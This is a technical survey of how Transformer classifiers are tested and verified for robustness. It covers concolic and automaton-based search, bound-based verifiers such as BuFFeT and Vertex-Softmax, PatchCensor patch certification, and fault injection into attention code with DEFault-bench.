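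The evidence for using SHAP to choose which input coordinates to change is much stronger than the evidence for ranking the branches. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, choosing coordinates this way raised the success rate on the larger convolutional network from 3% to 73%. A tester with limited time would do better to spend it on choosing the coordinates than on ranking the branches.

### The missing comparison with a gradient attack

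Neither version of Hong and colleagues' study includes a gradient attack, which is an important omission because gradient attacks use the same white-box access and run much faster. For a one-coordinate budget, a simple attack would calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 colour values, pick the coordinates with the steepest slopes and try several values at each. A tester could run it from many starting points for the same 900 seconds.

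Hong and colleagues argue that gradient attacks can suffer from noise and get stuck at local peaks. The earlier experiments with Attention-Fool support part of this concern, since ordinary PGD missed many failures that a better attack found. A solver can jump to a distant input, as it does from 2 to −3 in the toy example, but Hong and colleagues don't show whether this produces failures that a good gradient attack misses.

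The published comparisons with DeepConcolic don't settle the question either, because the tools had different limits on how they could change an image. Yu and colleagues ran both tools on 1,000 digit images, with ten minutes per image. PyCT, which could change up to 32 pixels, succeeded on 71.1% of images for the smaller convolutional network and 18% for the larger one. DeepConcolic, which could change every pixel but used the L∞ norm, succeeded on 7.2% and 1.1%. DeepConcolic's successful searches were much faster, averaging 5 seconds on the smaller network compared with 317 seconds for PyCT at 32 pixels.

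DeepConcolic succeeded on only one of the 100 images when Hong and colleagues ran it with the L∞ norm, but on 94 when they limited the number of changed pixels instead, although it altered those images heavily. DeepConcolic can therefore look far better or far worse than PyCT depending on the perturbation budget.

### Why the Transformers' lower rates don't show robustness

Out of 100 images, the tool flipped 40 to 54 labels on each of the three Transformers and 75 to 85 on each of the convolutional networks. These counts are minimums because the tool may miss flips that exist. The lower counts for Transformers could mean that fewer flips exist or that the tool misses more of them.

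The tool is likely to miss more failing inputs on Transformers than on convolutional networks. Convolutional networks branch at ReLUs, and a solver can represent the formulas on either side of each branch exactly. In attention, the tool works mainly with comparisons between scores and treats the attention weights as constants. It can therefore miss prediction flips that depend on a gradual shift in attention, and its formulas become less accurate as the input moves away from the starting point. Attention formulas also grow quickly, so the tool may run out of time before it reaches a useful branch.

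Differential evolution doesn't use these formulas, yet it also found fewer flips on the Transformers. This is only weak evidence of a real difference, because the search missed most of the flips that concolic testing found. It missed at least 42 on the first Transformer and at least 64 on ResNet18.

The two methods also rank the models differently. Concolic testing found more flips on ResNet18 than on VGG16, while differential evolution found more on VGG16. Among the Transformers, the third had the fewest flips under concolic testing and the most under differential evolution. The results evidently depend on how well each search suits each model. Even if both searches agreed, the experiment couldn't show that attention caused a difference in robustness, because the models differ in many other ways.

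For one-coordinate changes, the exhaustive test described above would show how many images have a flip. For larger budgets, a tester could combine the flips found by several kinds of search and count an image as unresolved when every search fails, since only a proof can show that no flip exists.

### Testing a simpler model in place of the Transformer

Another approach avoids softmax. The tester treats the neural network as a black box, builds a simpler model that imitates it and searches that model for failures. Any failure found this way is only a candidate until the tester confirms it on the original network.

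*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses this approach to imitate recurrent networks with a simpler model, a finite automaton. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. A learning algorithm runs the network on chosen sequences and builds an automaton from its classifications. When the automaton and the network classify a sequence differently, the algorithm uses that sequence to improve the automaton.

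A finite automaton works with a limited set of symbols, so it isn't well suited to sequences of numbers such as prices or sensor readings. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses register automata, which can store a few earlier numbers and compare new ones with them. For example, an automaton with one register can store the first number in a sequence and accept the sequence if the last number is larger.

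Such an automaton accepts 3, 5, 4. If only the last number can change, the smallest change that leads to rejection is from 4 to 3, a difference of 1. If the test also allows insertions, adding a 2 at the end leads to rejection too. This makes the failing sequence longer than the original. Most neural network verifiers exclude such cases because they fix the input length in advance.

Their tool, RAExc, combines the automaton with the original network in a loop:

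1. It collects the network's labels for sample sequences and searches for a small automaton that reproduces them.
2. It compares the automaton with the network on new samples. If they disagree too often, it revises the automaton.
3. For samples on which the two agree, it searches for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's label.
4. It runs the network on any sequence it finds. If the network's label changes too, the failure is real. If not, the tool uses the sequence to improve the automaton.

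The search in the third step is exact for the automaton. RAExc combines the automaton with a second one that calculates the weight of each change, then searches for the shortest path through the resulting graph. If the total weight of the shortest path to a different label is at least the perturbation budget, the automaton is robust for that sequence.

The graph grows quickly with the number of registers. Its size is roughly proportional to

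n · q · cᵏ⁺¹

where n is the length of the original sequence, q is the number of states, c is the number of constants in the problem and k is the number of registers. With n = 20, q = 5 and c = 30, this is 90,000 for one register and 81 million for three.

An exact result for the automaton doesn't prove that the same result holds for every input to the network. If RAExc accepts an automaton, it gives a statistical guarantee for sequences drawn from a chosen distribution. For example, if 1,000 random sequences from that distribution produce no disagreement, a tester can be 95% confident that the two models disagree on less than about 0.3% of such sequences. An attacker can search for any remaining disagreements, or for inputs that the distribution almost never produces.

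The method needs only the network's labels, so it works for an LSTM or a Transformer. Hong, Jiang and colleagues evaluated it on artificial sequence tasks and on digit images converted to sequences. It seems best suited to classifiers whose decisions depend on comparing a few numbers. It is a poor fit for language because the numerical order of tokens in a vocabulary has no meaning. Since the automaton contains no attention weights, a failure shows which sequence the Transformer gets wrong or labels differently, but not whether attention caused it.

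## Proving that no small change causes a failure

When a search finds no small change that causes a failure, one may still exist. A verifier can rule this out by calculating a range that is certain to contain every output the model can produce within the perturbation budget. For a classifier, the relevant output is the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero, no change within the budget can alter the label, whatever attack method is used.

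A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time. Most Transformer verifiers are sound but incomplete, because the ranges they calculate are wider than the real ones. These ranges can still be much tighter than bounds based on a Lipschitz constant, because they apply only to one input and its permitted changes, while a Lipschitz constant has to hold for a whole region of possible inputs.

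### Where bounds loosen in an attention layer

The simplest verifiers track only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity, so they lose information about how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Linear bounds instead keep each quantity between two linear functions of the input, so the two x terms cancel.

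Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the tokens, so linear bounds pass easily through the step that computes them. The bounds loosen at the next three steps.

The first is the product of a query entry q and a key entry k. Its graph is a curved surface, which the verifier has to replace with flat planes above and below. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, two upper planes are available, qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, but the first plane allows values up to 0.9 and the second up to 0.2. At q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the first plane is closer. A verifier that uses a single plane for the whole region will be far off somewhere, and these errors can add up because an attention score sums one such product for every entry of the key.

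Shi and colleagues next bound softmax in stages: the exponential of each score, the sum of the exponentials, the reciprocal of the sum, and finally the product of the exponential and the reciprocal. Each stage adds some error. For a score s between 0 and 1, the tightest straight-line upper bound on eˢ is 1 + 1.718s. At s = 0.5, this bound is 1.86, while eˢ is 1.65.

The third step multiplies the attention weights by the values. Both are uncertain, so the verifier again needs planes to bound their product. The resulting errors carry over to the next layer, where they widen the ranges of the new queries and keys.

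Shi and colleagues measured how quickly the bounds worsen with depth. They trained small sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and allowed one word's vector to move by a limited L2 distance. The table gives the largest distance each method could prove safe, averaged over ten sentences and the positions in them. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that flips the label.

| Layers | Separate ranges | Linear bounds | Nearest label-flipping word |
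|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With three layers, linear bounds rule out a label change only within about 7% of the distance to the nearest label-flipping word. Vectors that match no word may account for some of the gap, since they could flip the label at a shorter distance. But the last column barely changes with depth while the proven distance falls by 85%, which suggests that looser bounds are the main cause of the gap.

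### Verifiers from 2020 to 2023

Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier is still the baseline in the 2026 papers on query-key products. It combines forward and backward calculations and took about 26 seconds in a test on Yelp, while a purely backward version took 140 seconds and produced almost the same bounds.

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced a verifier based on zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a central value plus a sum of shared error terms. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Pei Huang, Dennis Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier was much more efficient than Shi's method but did not prove more.

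*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the earlier linear bounds on softmax with tighter, curved ones. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so standard optimization methods can still handle them.

Another approach is to change the model. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied Transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, they could write the search for the smallest change that causes a failure as an exact optimization problem. On a lane-departure warning task, their Transformers were not necessarily more robust than ordinary feedforward networks. The method gives exact answers for these models, but those answers don't apply to models that use softmax.

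### Better planes for the query-key product

Shi and colleagues used the same rule to choose an upper and a lower plane for every product, giving the smallest possible average gap between the planes and the real product. Pei Huang and colleagues point out that a proof depends on the gap at the worst input, which may be far from average. Shi and colleagues had already shown that a second pair of planes has the same average gap, and Pei Huang and colleagues noticed that any mixture of the two pairs does too. Their verifier therefore uses gradient descent to adjust the mixture for each product and raise the final lower bound on the margin.

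The toy model from the second section shows why this helps. With v between −2 and 0, the first token's score with itself, leaving out 1/√2, is 3(v + 1)², which is never negative. Three choices of lower plane give these results:

| Lower plane | Formula | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Shi's choice | −6(v + 1) − 3 | −9 |
| The alternative | 6(v + 1) − 3 | −9 |
| Half of each | −3 | −3 |

The mixture gives a much better bound than either plane alone, but only matches the bound of −3 from multiplying the two ranges directly. No mixture reaches the true minimum of 0, because the planes don't account for the dependence between the query and key.

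Pei Huang and colleagues' second method places a bowl-shaped surface under the product, with an average gap one third smaller than that of the best plane. The final bound is a plane that touches the bowl at an adjustable point, so this advantage is partly lost. Mixing Shi's planes gave a larger average safe distance than the bowl method in all 18 comparisons.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four heads per layer and vectors of length 256, and allowed one token's vector to change. For three-layer models and the L2 norm, mixing the planes raised the average safe distance from 0.130 to 0.142 (9%) on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 (3%) on film reviews. Checking one distance took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for Shi's method.

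The paper reports safe distances, not the share of inputs certified at a fixed budget. Its introduction says that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, but the results show only that it proved a larger safe distance in more than 85% of cases.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* arrives at the same family of planes by a different route. The tightest upper bound from two planes U₁ and U₂ is whichever is lower at each point, and this can be written with a ReLU:

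min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

Verifiers for ordinary networks already have good ways to bound a ReLU. One is to replace ReLU(z) with a line αz that lies below it, where α is between 0 and 1. The formula then becomes (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a mixture of the two planes. Setting α to 0 gives Shi's choice.

The paper's tool, BuFFeT, has two versions. The fast version sets each α to 0 or 1 by comparing how far the ReLU's input can go above and below zero. The slow version optimizes every α and stops as soon as the margin's lower bound becomes positive.

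BuFFeT's tests covered models with up to six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of length 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The tool ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, and each task allowed one word's vector to change within an L1 limit. On six-layer models, the fast version proved safe distances up to 1.8 times as large as those from Shi's method, and the slow version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the maximum was about 2.7 times. With one layer, however, the three methods performed about equally on film reviews.

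The slow version took an average of 974 seconds to find the safe distance for a six-layer film-review model, compared with 13 seconds for the fast version and 11 for Shi's method. For a tester with many inputs, it is reasonable to use the fast version by default and the slow one only for cases that remain unsettled.

Better planes and better softmax bounds can also be combined for a larger gain, though all the gains were modest in a small test on a three-layer model. Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds improved the margin's lower bound by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT's slow version by 0.5%, and the combination by 1.6%.

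### The exact bound for softmax

Once a verifier has a range for each score in a row, it must compute the largest or smallest possible weighted sum of the values. Earlier methods bound the attention weights first, then combine those bounds with the values. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve the two steps together and get the exact maximum or minimum.

Suppose a row has three tokens with values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A single weight is largest when its own score is 1 and the others are 0, which gives e/(e + 2), or about 0.576. Bounding each weight separately therefore gives

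3 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.576 + 0 ≈ 2.30

This total is impossible, because the first two weights alone would add up to 1.15. Requiring the weights to sum to one, while keeping each between its separate minimum of 0.155 and maximum of 0.576, lowers the bound to about 2.00. The true maximum is lower still:

(3e + 1) / (e + 2) ≈ 1.94

It occurs when the scores are (1, 0, 0), which is a corner of the box of possible scores.

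The maximum is always at a corner because raising one token's score pulls the output towards that token's value. If the other scores stay fixed, the output moves in only one direction as this score rises, so one end of the score's range gives an output at least as large as any point inside it. The same argument applies to every score in turn.

Three scores give 2³ = 8 corners, and 128 scores would give about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Fortunately, almost all of them can be ruled out. At the maximum, every token whose value is above the output should have its highest score, and every token whose value is below the output should have its lowest. If the verifier sorts the tokens from the largest value to the smallest, it only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones. In the example, this leaves four corners:

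| Scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.94 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.69 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |

K tokens give K + 1 candidates, so 128 tokens need only 129 checks. To find the minimum, the verifier sorts the values in the opposite order.

If the label is safe as long as the output stays below 2, the exact bound of 1.94 proves that it is safe, but the separate bounds give 2.30, which is too high to prove it.

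Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can improve on this bound using only the values and the separate score ranges. A tighter bound needs other information, such as how the scores vary with each other or with the values. In the example, the true maximum is 1.69 if the first two scores always rise and fall together, and about 1.41 if the first token's value falls from 3 to 2 as its score rises from 0 to 1. Vertex-Softmax returns 1.94 in both cases.

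### Certified rates with Vertex-Softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added the method to CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. Every pixel could change by a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. For handwritten digits, the table gives the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified:

| Task | Tokens | Pixel limit | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
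|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 only | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 only | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large with two classes, where the verifier only has to prove that the correct class keeps a higher score than one other class. With ten classes, it must prove this for nine other classes, and few images pass.

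The improvement was smaller on complete Transformer blocks, which add a feedforward network after attention. On Fashion-MNIST with a pixel limit of 0.02, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. Without an attack, the model classified 70.8% of the test images correctly. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 0.01, the certified share rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Solving softmax exactly takes almost no time. On digit images, sorting the values and checking the corners took about 0.0002 seconds of the 1.13 seconds per image that a complete run took. Calculating the ranges for the scores, values and later layers took nearly all the rest. CROWN alone took about 0.11 seconds.

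Those other ranges also cause much of the remaining looseness. In one tiny test case, the exact solution removed a softmax error of 0.048 but left an error of 0.157 from the value bounds. In a separate test on artificial attention rows, Vertex-Softmax certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. An exact softmax bound is therefore not enough to certify longer inputs when the score ranges are wide.

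### Certifying against patches by masking attention

*PatchCensor* (Yuheng Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) avoids bounds on softmax. It is designed to detect a single adversarial patch whose position and pixel values are unknown. It relies on a vision Transformer's ability to ignore part of an image without retraining. If no token can attend to the masked tokens, the pixels under the mask have no effect on the prediction.

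The method works as follows:

1. Choose the largest adversarial patch to defend against, and work out how many of the model's own image patches it could touch in each direction.
2. Slide a mask of that size over the grid, one position at a time, and run the model once for each position.
3. Accept the prediction only if every masked run gives the same label as the ordinary run. Otherwise, raise a warning.

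A 224 by 224 pixel image split into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. An adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of the image and can touch up to three tokens in each direction, so the mask covers 3 by 3 tokens. The mask has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions, and at least one of them hides the adversarial patch completely.

Suppose all 144 masked runs give the correct label for the original image, and an attacker then adds a patch. The run whose mask covers the patch receives the same visible pixels as before, so it still gives the correct label. If any other run's label changes, the labels differ and the system raises a warning. The attacked image can therefore pass the check only if it keeps its correct label. This argument covers every possible pattern within the patch, including those that Attention-Fool would produce.

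Yuheng Huang and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16, which has about 87 million parameters and classified 81.8% of ImageNet images correctly. These are the results without any extra training:

| Patch size | Images on which all runs agree | Images certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the image | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| 2% | 73.5% | 67.2% |
| 8.2% | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 39.1% | 37.1% |

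The method raises a warning on 26.5% of unattacked images when defending against 2% patches. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not if the system needs an answer for every image. Training the model on images with missing patches raised the share of images certified from 67.2% to 69.4%. Results were worse on traffic signs, which fill most of the picture, so a mask is more likely to hide something important. Without the extra training, 40.9% of traffic sign images were certified against 2% patches.

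Passing the check does not prove that an image is safe. On one photograph of a mud turtle, 69 runs gave the correct label and 53 gave "terrapin", so the original image failed the check. After an attack, all 122 runs gave "terrapin" and the image passed with the wrong label. The proof applies only when the runs agreed on the original image, and a deployed system does not have the original to check. Yuheng Huang and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as statistical. If new images resemble the test set, then for at least 67.2% of them, an attacker with one patch covering 2% of the image cannot cause an undetected error. The guarantee doesn't cover several patches at once.

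### Verified models and deployed models

PatchCensor works on a full-sized vision Transformer because it only has to run the model many times. Methods that calculate bounds through attention are limited to much smaller models:

| Method | Largest model tested | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Shi's linear bounds | 3 layers, vectors of length 256 | One or two word vectors |
| Pei Huang's mixed planes | 3 layers, vectors of length 256 | One or two word vectors |
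| BuFFeT | 6 layers, vectors of length 512 | One word vector |
| Vertex-Softmax | 1 layer, vectors of length 32 in the complete block | Every pixel, slightly |
| PatchCensor | ViT-L/16, 24 layers, vectors of length 1,024 | Any pixels within one patch |

BuFFeT's six-layer model has about 9.4 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. The base version of BERT has about 85 million by the same count, nine times as many. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a small language model by current standards, is roughly 700 times as large as BuFFeT's model. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because their bounds would have been too loose. Pei Huang and colleagues gave similar reasons in 2026 and also cited limited computing resources.

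The models in these proofs differ from the usual Transformer in design as well as size. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization because the division loosened the bounds, and BuFFeT's standard models leave it out too. The Vertex-Softmax experiments don't include deep models with layer normalization. A proof for one of these simplified models does not carry over to a model with the usual design.

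For text, the proofs also cover only a small ball around a word's vector, and this ball may contain few meaningful words. The BuFFeT paper suggests instead using a box around the vectors of acceptable substitutes.

Researchers have turned to other guarantees for large language models. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention erase-and-check, which guarantees the behaviour of a safety filter around the model when an attacker can add only a limited amount of text. Other methods give statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a chosen distribution. None of these guarantees covers the Transformer's own output for every permitted input.

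### What "unknown" means

A verifier returns "unknown" when it has found neither a proof nor a failing input. A failing input may exist, the bounds may be too loose, or the tool may have run out of time or memory. In the example with three tokens, a verifier that bounds each weight separately can't prove that the output stays below 2, even though the output never exceeds 1.94.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-Softmax with a verifier that splits hard problems into cases. They gave the verifier 600 seconds for each of 24 problems on a small attention model. It proved 12, returned "unknown" for ten and stopped with an error on two. Vertex-Softmax proved 15 of the same problems in a fraction of a second each, so at least three of the problems the verifier left unsettled had no failing input. On another 24 problems, the verifier proved seven and Vertex-Softmax proved 12.

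The certified share is a minimum for the model's robust accuracy and should not be treated as the robust accuracy itself. On Fashion-MNIST, that minimum is 14.0%. An attack on the same images, with the same pixel limit, would give a maximum. If the attack left 50% of the images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy would be between 14% and 50%. A test report should therefore give three counts: inputs proved safe, inputs with a confirmed failure, and inputs whose status is unknown.

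A tester can reduce the third group by running a stronger attack, using tighter bounds or dividing the permitted changes into smaller regions and verifying each one. Lowering the perturbation budget also produces more proofs, but of a weaker claim.

Even a successful proof depends on how the computer rounds numbers. The Vertex-Softmax theorems assume exact real numbers, but the experiments used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked the Fashion-MNIST results at a pixel limit of 0.02 and found no certified margins between 0 and 0.0001, where rounding would be most likely to matter. For a strict proof, the verifier has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe how to do this for the softmax step, but the rest of the verifier would need the same treatment.

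## Injecting known faults into attention code

A model can fail an adversarial test because of a weakness learned in training or a bug in the code that runs it. Both can produce the same label flip, but a learned weakness calls for more training, while a bug has to be fixed in the code.

### Telling a coding mistake from a learned weakness

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Some layers of Google's Gemma 3 restrict attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30% without any error message, and developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem. An adversarial tester using vLLM could easily have concluded that Gemma 3 had never learned to use distant tokens.

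A coding mistake can also make a model look more robust. Suppose the code leaves out the division by √d in a trained model with d = 64. Every attention score becomes eight times as large, so a gap of 5 between two scores becomes 40. The slope of the attention weight falls from 0.0066 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a gradient attack may fail for that reason alone.

To tell whether a failure comes from the code or the weights, a tester can run the same weights and inputs through a second, trusted implementation. If the failure disappears, the first implementation probably has a fault. If it remains, the weakness is probably in the weights, although a coding mistake during training may have caused it.

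EKKA automates this comparison. It uses AI agents to match up the parts of the two programs, then calculates an error ratio for each part:

‖suspect output − exact output‖ / ‖reference output − exact output‖

The suspect and reference outputs come from low-precision arithmetic, and the exact output comes from the reference program at full precision. A ratio near 1 therefore means the difference is no larger than ordinary rounding error. In tests, 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less, while faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to about 1,094. On 17 real errors, EKKA listed the faulty component among its top three suspects in 80% of single attempts.

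### Real faults in attention code

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, collected 555 faults from 96 projects, using bug reports and forum posts from 2021 to 2024. They classified 292, just over half, as specific to attention. The rest were general programming errors or matched existing categories of deep learning faults.

| Category | Share of the 292 | Typical mistakes |
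|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | The mask has the wrong shape or contents, or the code applies it after softmax |
| Projections and heads | 21.9% | Query and key sizes don't match, or training skips newly added weights |
| Kernels (low-level attention code) | 18.5% | The hardware doesn't support the kernel, or the program silently switches to a slower one |
| Score computation | 13.0% | The code omits the division by √d or mishandles number precision |
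| Position handling | 11.6% | Tokens get the wrong position, or the text is longer than the model supports |
| Key-value cache | 7.9% | The model reuses outdated keys and values |
| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | A wrong setting turns off a feature such as relative positions |

The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that a decoder doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. One fault in BERT arose when caching was used with relative positions. The code didn't update the positions of new tokens, which gave them the wrong attention weights and corrupted the output without a warning.

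Of the attention-specific faults, 63.8% caused an obvious error such as a crash. Another 21.9% were silent, meaning that they produced wrong output without an error, and 14.2% showed up only after long use or in rare conditions. The true share of silent faults is probably higher, because the study could include only faults that someone had noticed and reported. Checking only for crashes would also miss many faults in the programs that run language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that more than 35% of bugs in five such programs had other symptoms.

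Over half of the faults were specific to attention, but the researchers found the reports by searching for terms such as "attention" and "transformer". The result therefore doesn't mean that attention causes half of all faults in Transformer software.

### Four diagnostic rules

Jahan and colleagues turned the most common combinations of symptom and cause into four rules:

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Faults covered | Confidence |
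|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched sizes or number types in the queries, keys or values, or invalid numbers in them | Projections and heads | 27 | 93% |
| Attention entropy below 0.1, a position index beyond the end of the text, or weights that don't sum to one | Masking | 25 | 91% |
| A mask with the wrong shape, infinite or invalid numbers in the mask, or attention to padding | Masking | 20 | 87% |
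| A text too long for the kernel, or too little memory | Kernels | 15 | 90% |

Confidence is the share of cases with the warning sign that had the predicted fault. The paper reports that the rules explain 33.0% of attention-specific faults, but the counts in its table add up to 87 out of 292, or 29.8%. The confidence figures may also be too high for new faults, because the researchers measured them on the same data they used to write the rules.

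The two masking rules need changes before a tester can use them as automatic checks. One rule warns of low entropy, but the first token in a correct decoder can attend only to itself, so its attention weights have zero entropy and trigger the warning. The paper also links low entropy to uniform attention, which actually has the highest possible entropy. The other rule treats infinite values in a mask as an error, although decoders normally use minus infinity to block later tokens.

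### Mutation testing and DEFault-bench

Mutation testing checks a test suite by adding known faults to the program. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a mutation operator is a rule for making one. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test can distinguish it from the original. A suite that kills 40 of 50 mutants has a mutation score of 80%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that, in ordinary software, mutation-based measures track the ability to find faults better than statement or branch coverage does.

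Researchers have injected known faults into neural networks since at least 2018. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes DeepMutation, an early tool that can alter the training data, the training code or the trained model. Its mutation operators did not target attention.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEFault-bench, which has 52 operators for injecting faults. Of these, 29 target attention and follow the seven categories of the 2025 taxonomy. They include swapping the queries and keys, shifting token positions and reusing an outdated cache. The other 23 alter other parts of the architecture, such as the word vectors, feedforward layers and layer normalization.

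The two papers disagree about where to apply dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. The 2025 taxonomy lists dropout after softmax as a common error, whereas DEFault-bench injects dropout before softmax as the fault. The benchmark follows standard practice, which is to apply dropout after softmax. Setting a score to zero before softmax doesn't remove the token, because exp(0) is 1. With scores of 5 and 0, setting the 5 to zero changes the weights from 0.993 and 0.007 to 0.5 each.

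The benchmark uses four encoders and three decoders with 66 to 125 million parameters. Training is partly random, so a difference between one normal run and one faulty run could be due to chance. Jahan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model five times with the fault and five times without it, using matching random seeds. They applied a one-sided sign-flip test, which compares the observed differences with all 32 ways of reversing their signs. The lowest possible p-value is 1/32 (0.031) and the next is 2/32 (0.063), so with a cutoff of 0.05, a mutant is killed only if performance moves in the expected direction in all five pairs.

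The size of the change doesn't matter, so even a tiny drop in accuracy kills a mutant if it is consistent. The test killed 1,598 of 1,955 encoder mutants (81.7%) and 1,180 of 2,141 decoder mutants (55.1%). Even if every surviving mutant had no effect, chance would account for only about 43 of the 2,778 kills.

### Replacing an attention mask with zeros

One operator, MZM, replaces a valid attention mask with zeros. To process several texts at once, a program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The mask adds minus infinity to the scores for padding, which makes their attention weights zero, and adds 0 to the other scores. A mask of all zeros therefore lets every token attend to the padding. (Some software libraries use a different format in which 0 means "ignore this token". Putting zeros there would block the real words instead.)

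Suppose a text has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 10, 20 and 30. The program adds two padding tokens, each with a score of 0 and a value of 0:

| Mask | Weights on the text | Weights on the padding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0, 0 | 14.2 |
| All zeros | 0.564, 0.207, 0.076 | 0.076, 0.076 | 12.1 |

With ten padding tokens, the output falls to 7.5. The result for one text now depends on the length of the longest text processed with it. If the original and edited sentences run in different batches, the label may flip because the amount of padding changed, and an adversarial tester may wrongly blame the edit.

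The most direct test is to run a text alone and then with extra padding. Apart from rounding, the outputs should be identical. Several other tests would miss the fault:

- Gradient attacks, concolic testing and verification usually work on one input at a time. If that input has no padding, the mutant and the original compute exactly the same thing.
- A standard vision Transformer receives the same number of patches for every image, so it has no padding to mask.
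- An accuracy test may miss the fault if the model was fine-tuned with the faulty mask, because training can teach it to give padding little weight. This may be one reason why masking had one of the lowest mutation scores among encoders.

Removing the padding mask could raise a coverage score. The attention weights on padding, which are always zero under a correct mask, then vary and can fill new bins in a criterion that counts attention weights.

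For decoders, whose mask also hides later tokens, DEFault-bench has an operator that unblocks a fraction of those positions. The model can then see some of the tokens it is supposed to predict, which may improve its perplexity. A test that checks only for worse perplexity would miss this fault. A better test is to change the last token of a text and check that the outputs at all earlier positions stay the same.

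### Detecting and locating the faults

Jahan and colleagues also built a diagnostic tool, DEFault++. It records measurements from each part of a model during fine-tuning, such as the entropy of the attention weights and the share of attention that goes to padding. A small neural network then predicts whether the run is faulty, which component is responsible and the root cause. A graph of how data flows through a Transformer determines which measurements the network combines.

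The researchers tested the tool on combinations of model and task that it had not seen in training. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of faults found (recall):

| Task | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Identify the component | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Identify the root cause | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| Detect a fault with the best earlier tool | 0.566 | 0.702 |

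The earlier tools are a weak baseline. Half of the runs in the benchmark are faulty, so a tool that labeled every run faulty would score 0.667, higher than the best earlier tool's score on encoders.

The precision and recall of DEFault++ imply that it wrongly flags about 21% of normal encoder runs and 9% of normal decoder runs. If only one encoder run in ten were faulty, about 31% of the encoder alarms would be correct. The benchmark also leaves out every mutant that survived the five-seed test, including 45% of the decoder mutants. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well DEFault++ detects faults that leave accuracy or perplexity unchanged, which are the hardest to notice.

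DEFault++ did less well on real faults. The researchers reproduced 11 faults from public projects, and the tool detected eight. It identified the right component for all eight but the root cause of only four. One of the three faults it missed caused a crash before it could collect any measurements. The paper does not give a false alarm rate for the repaired versions.

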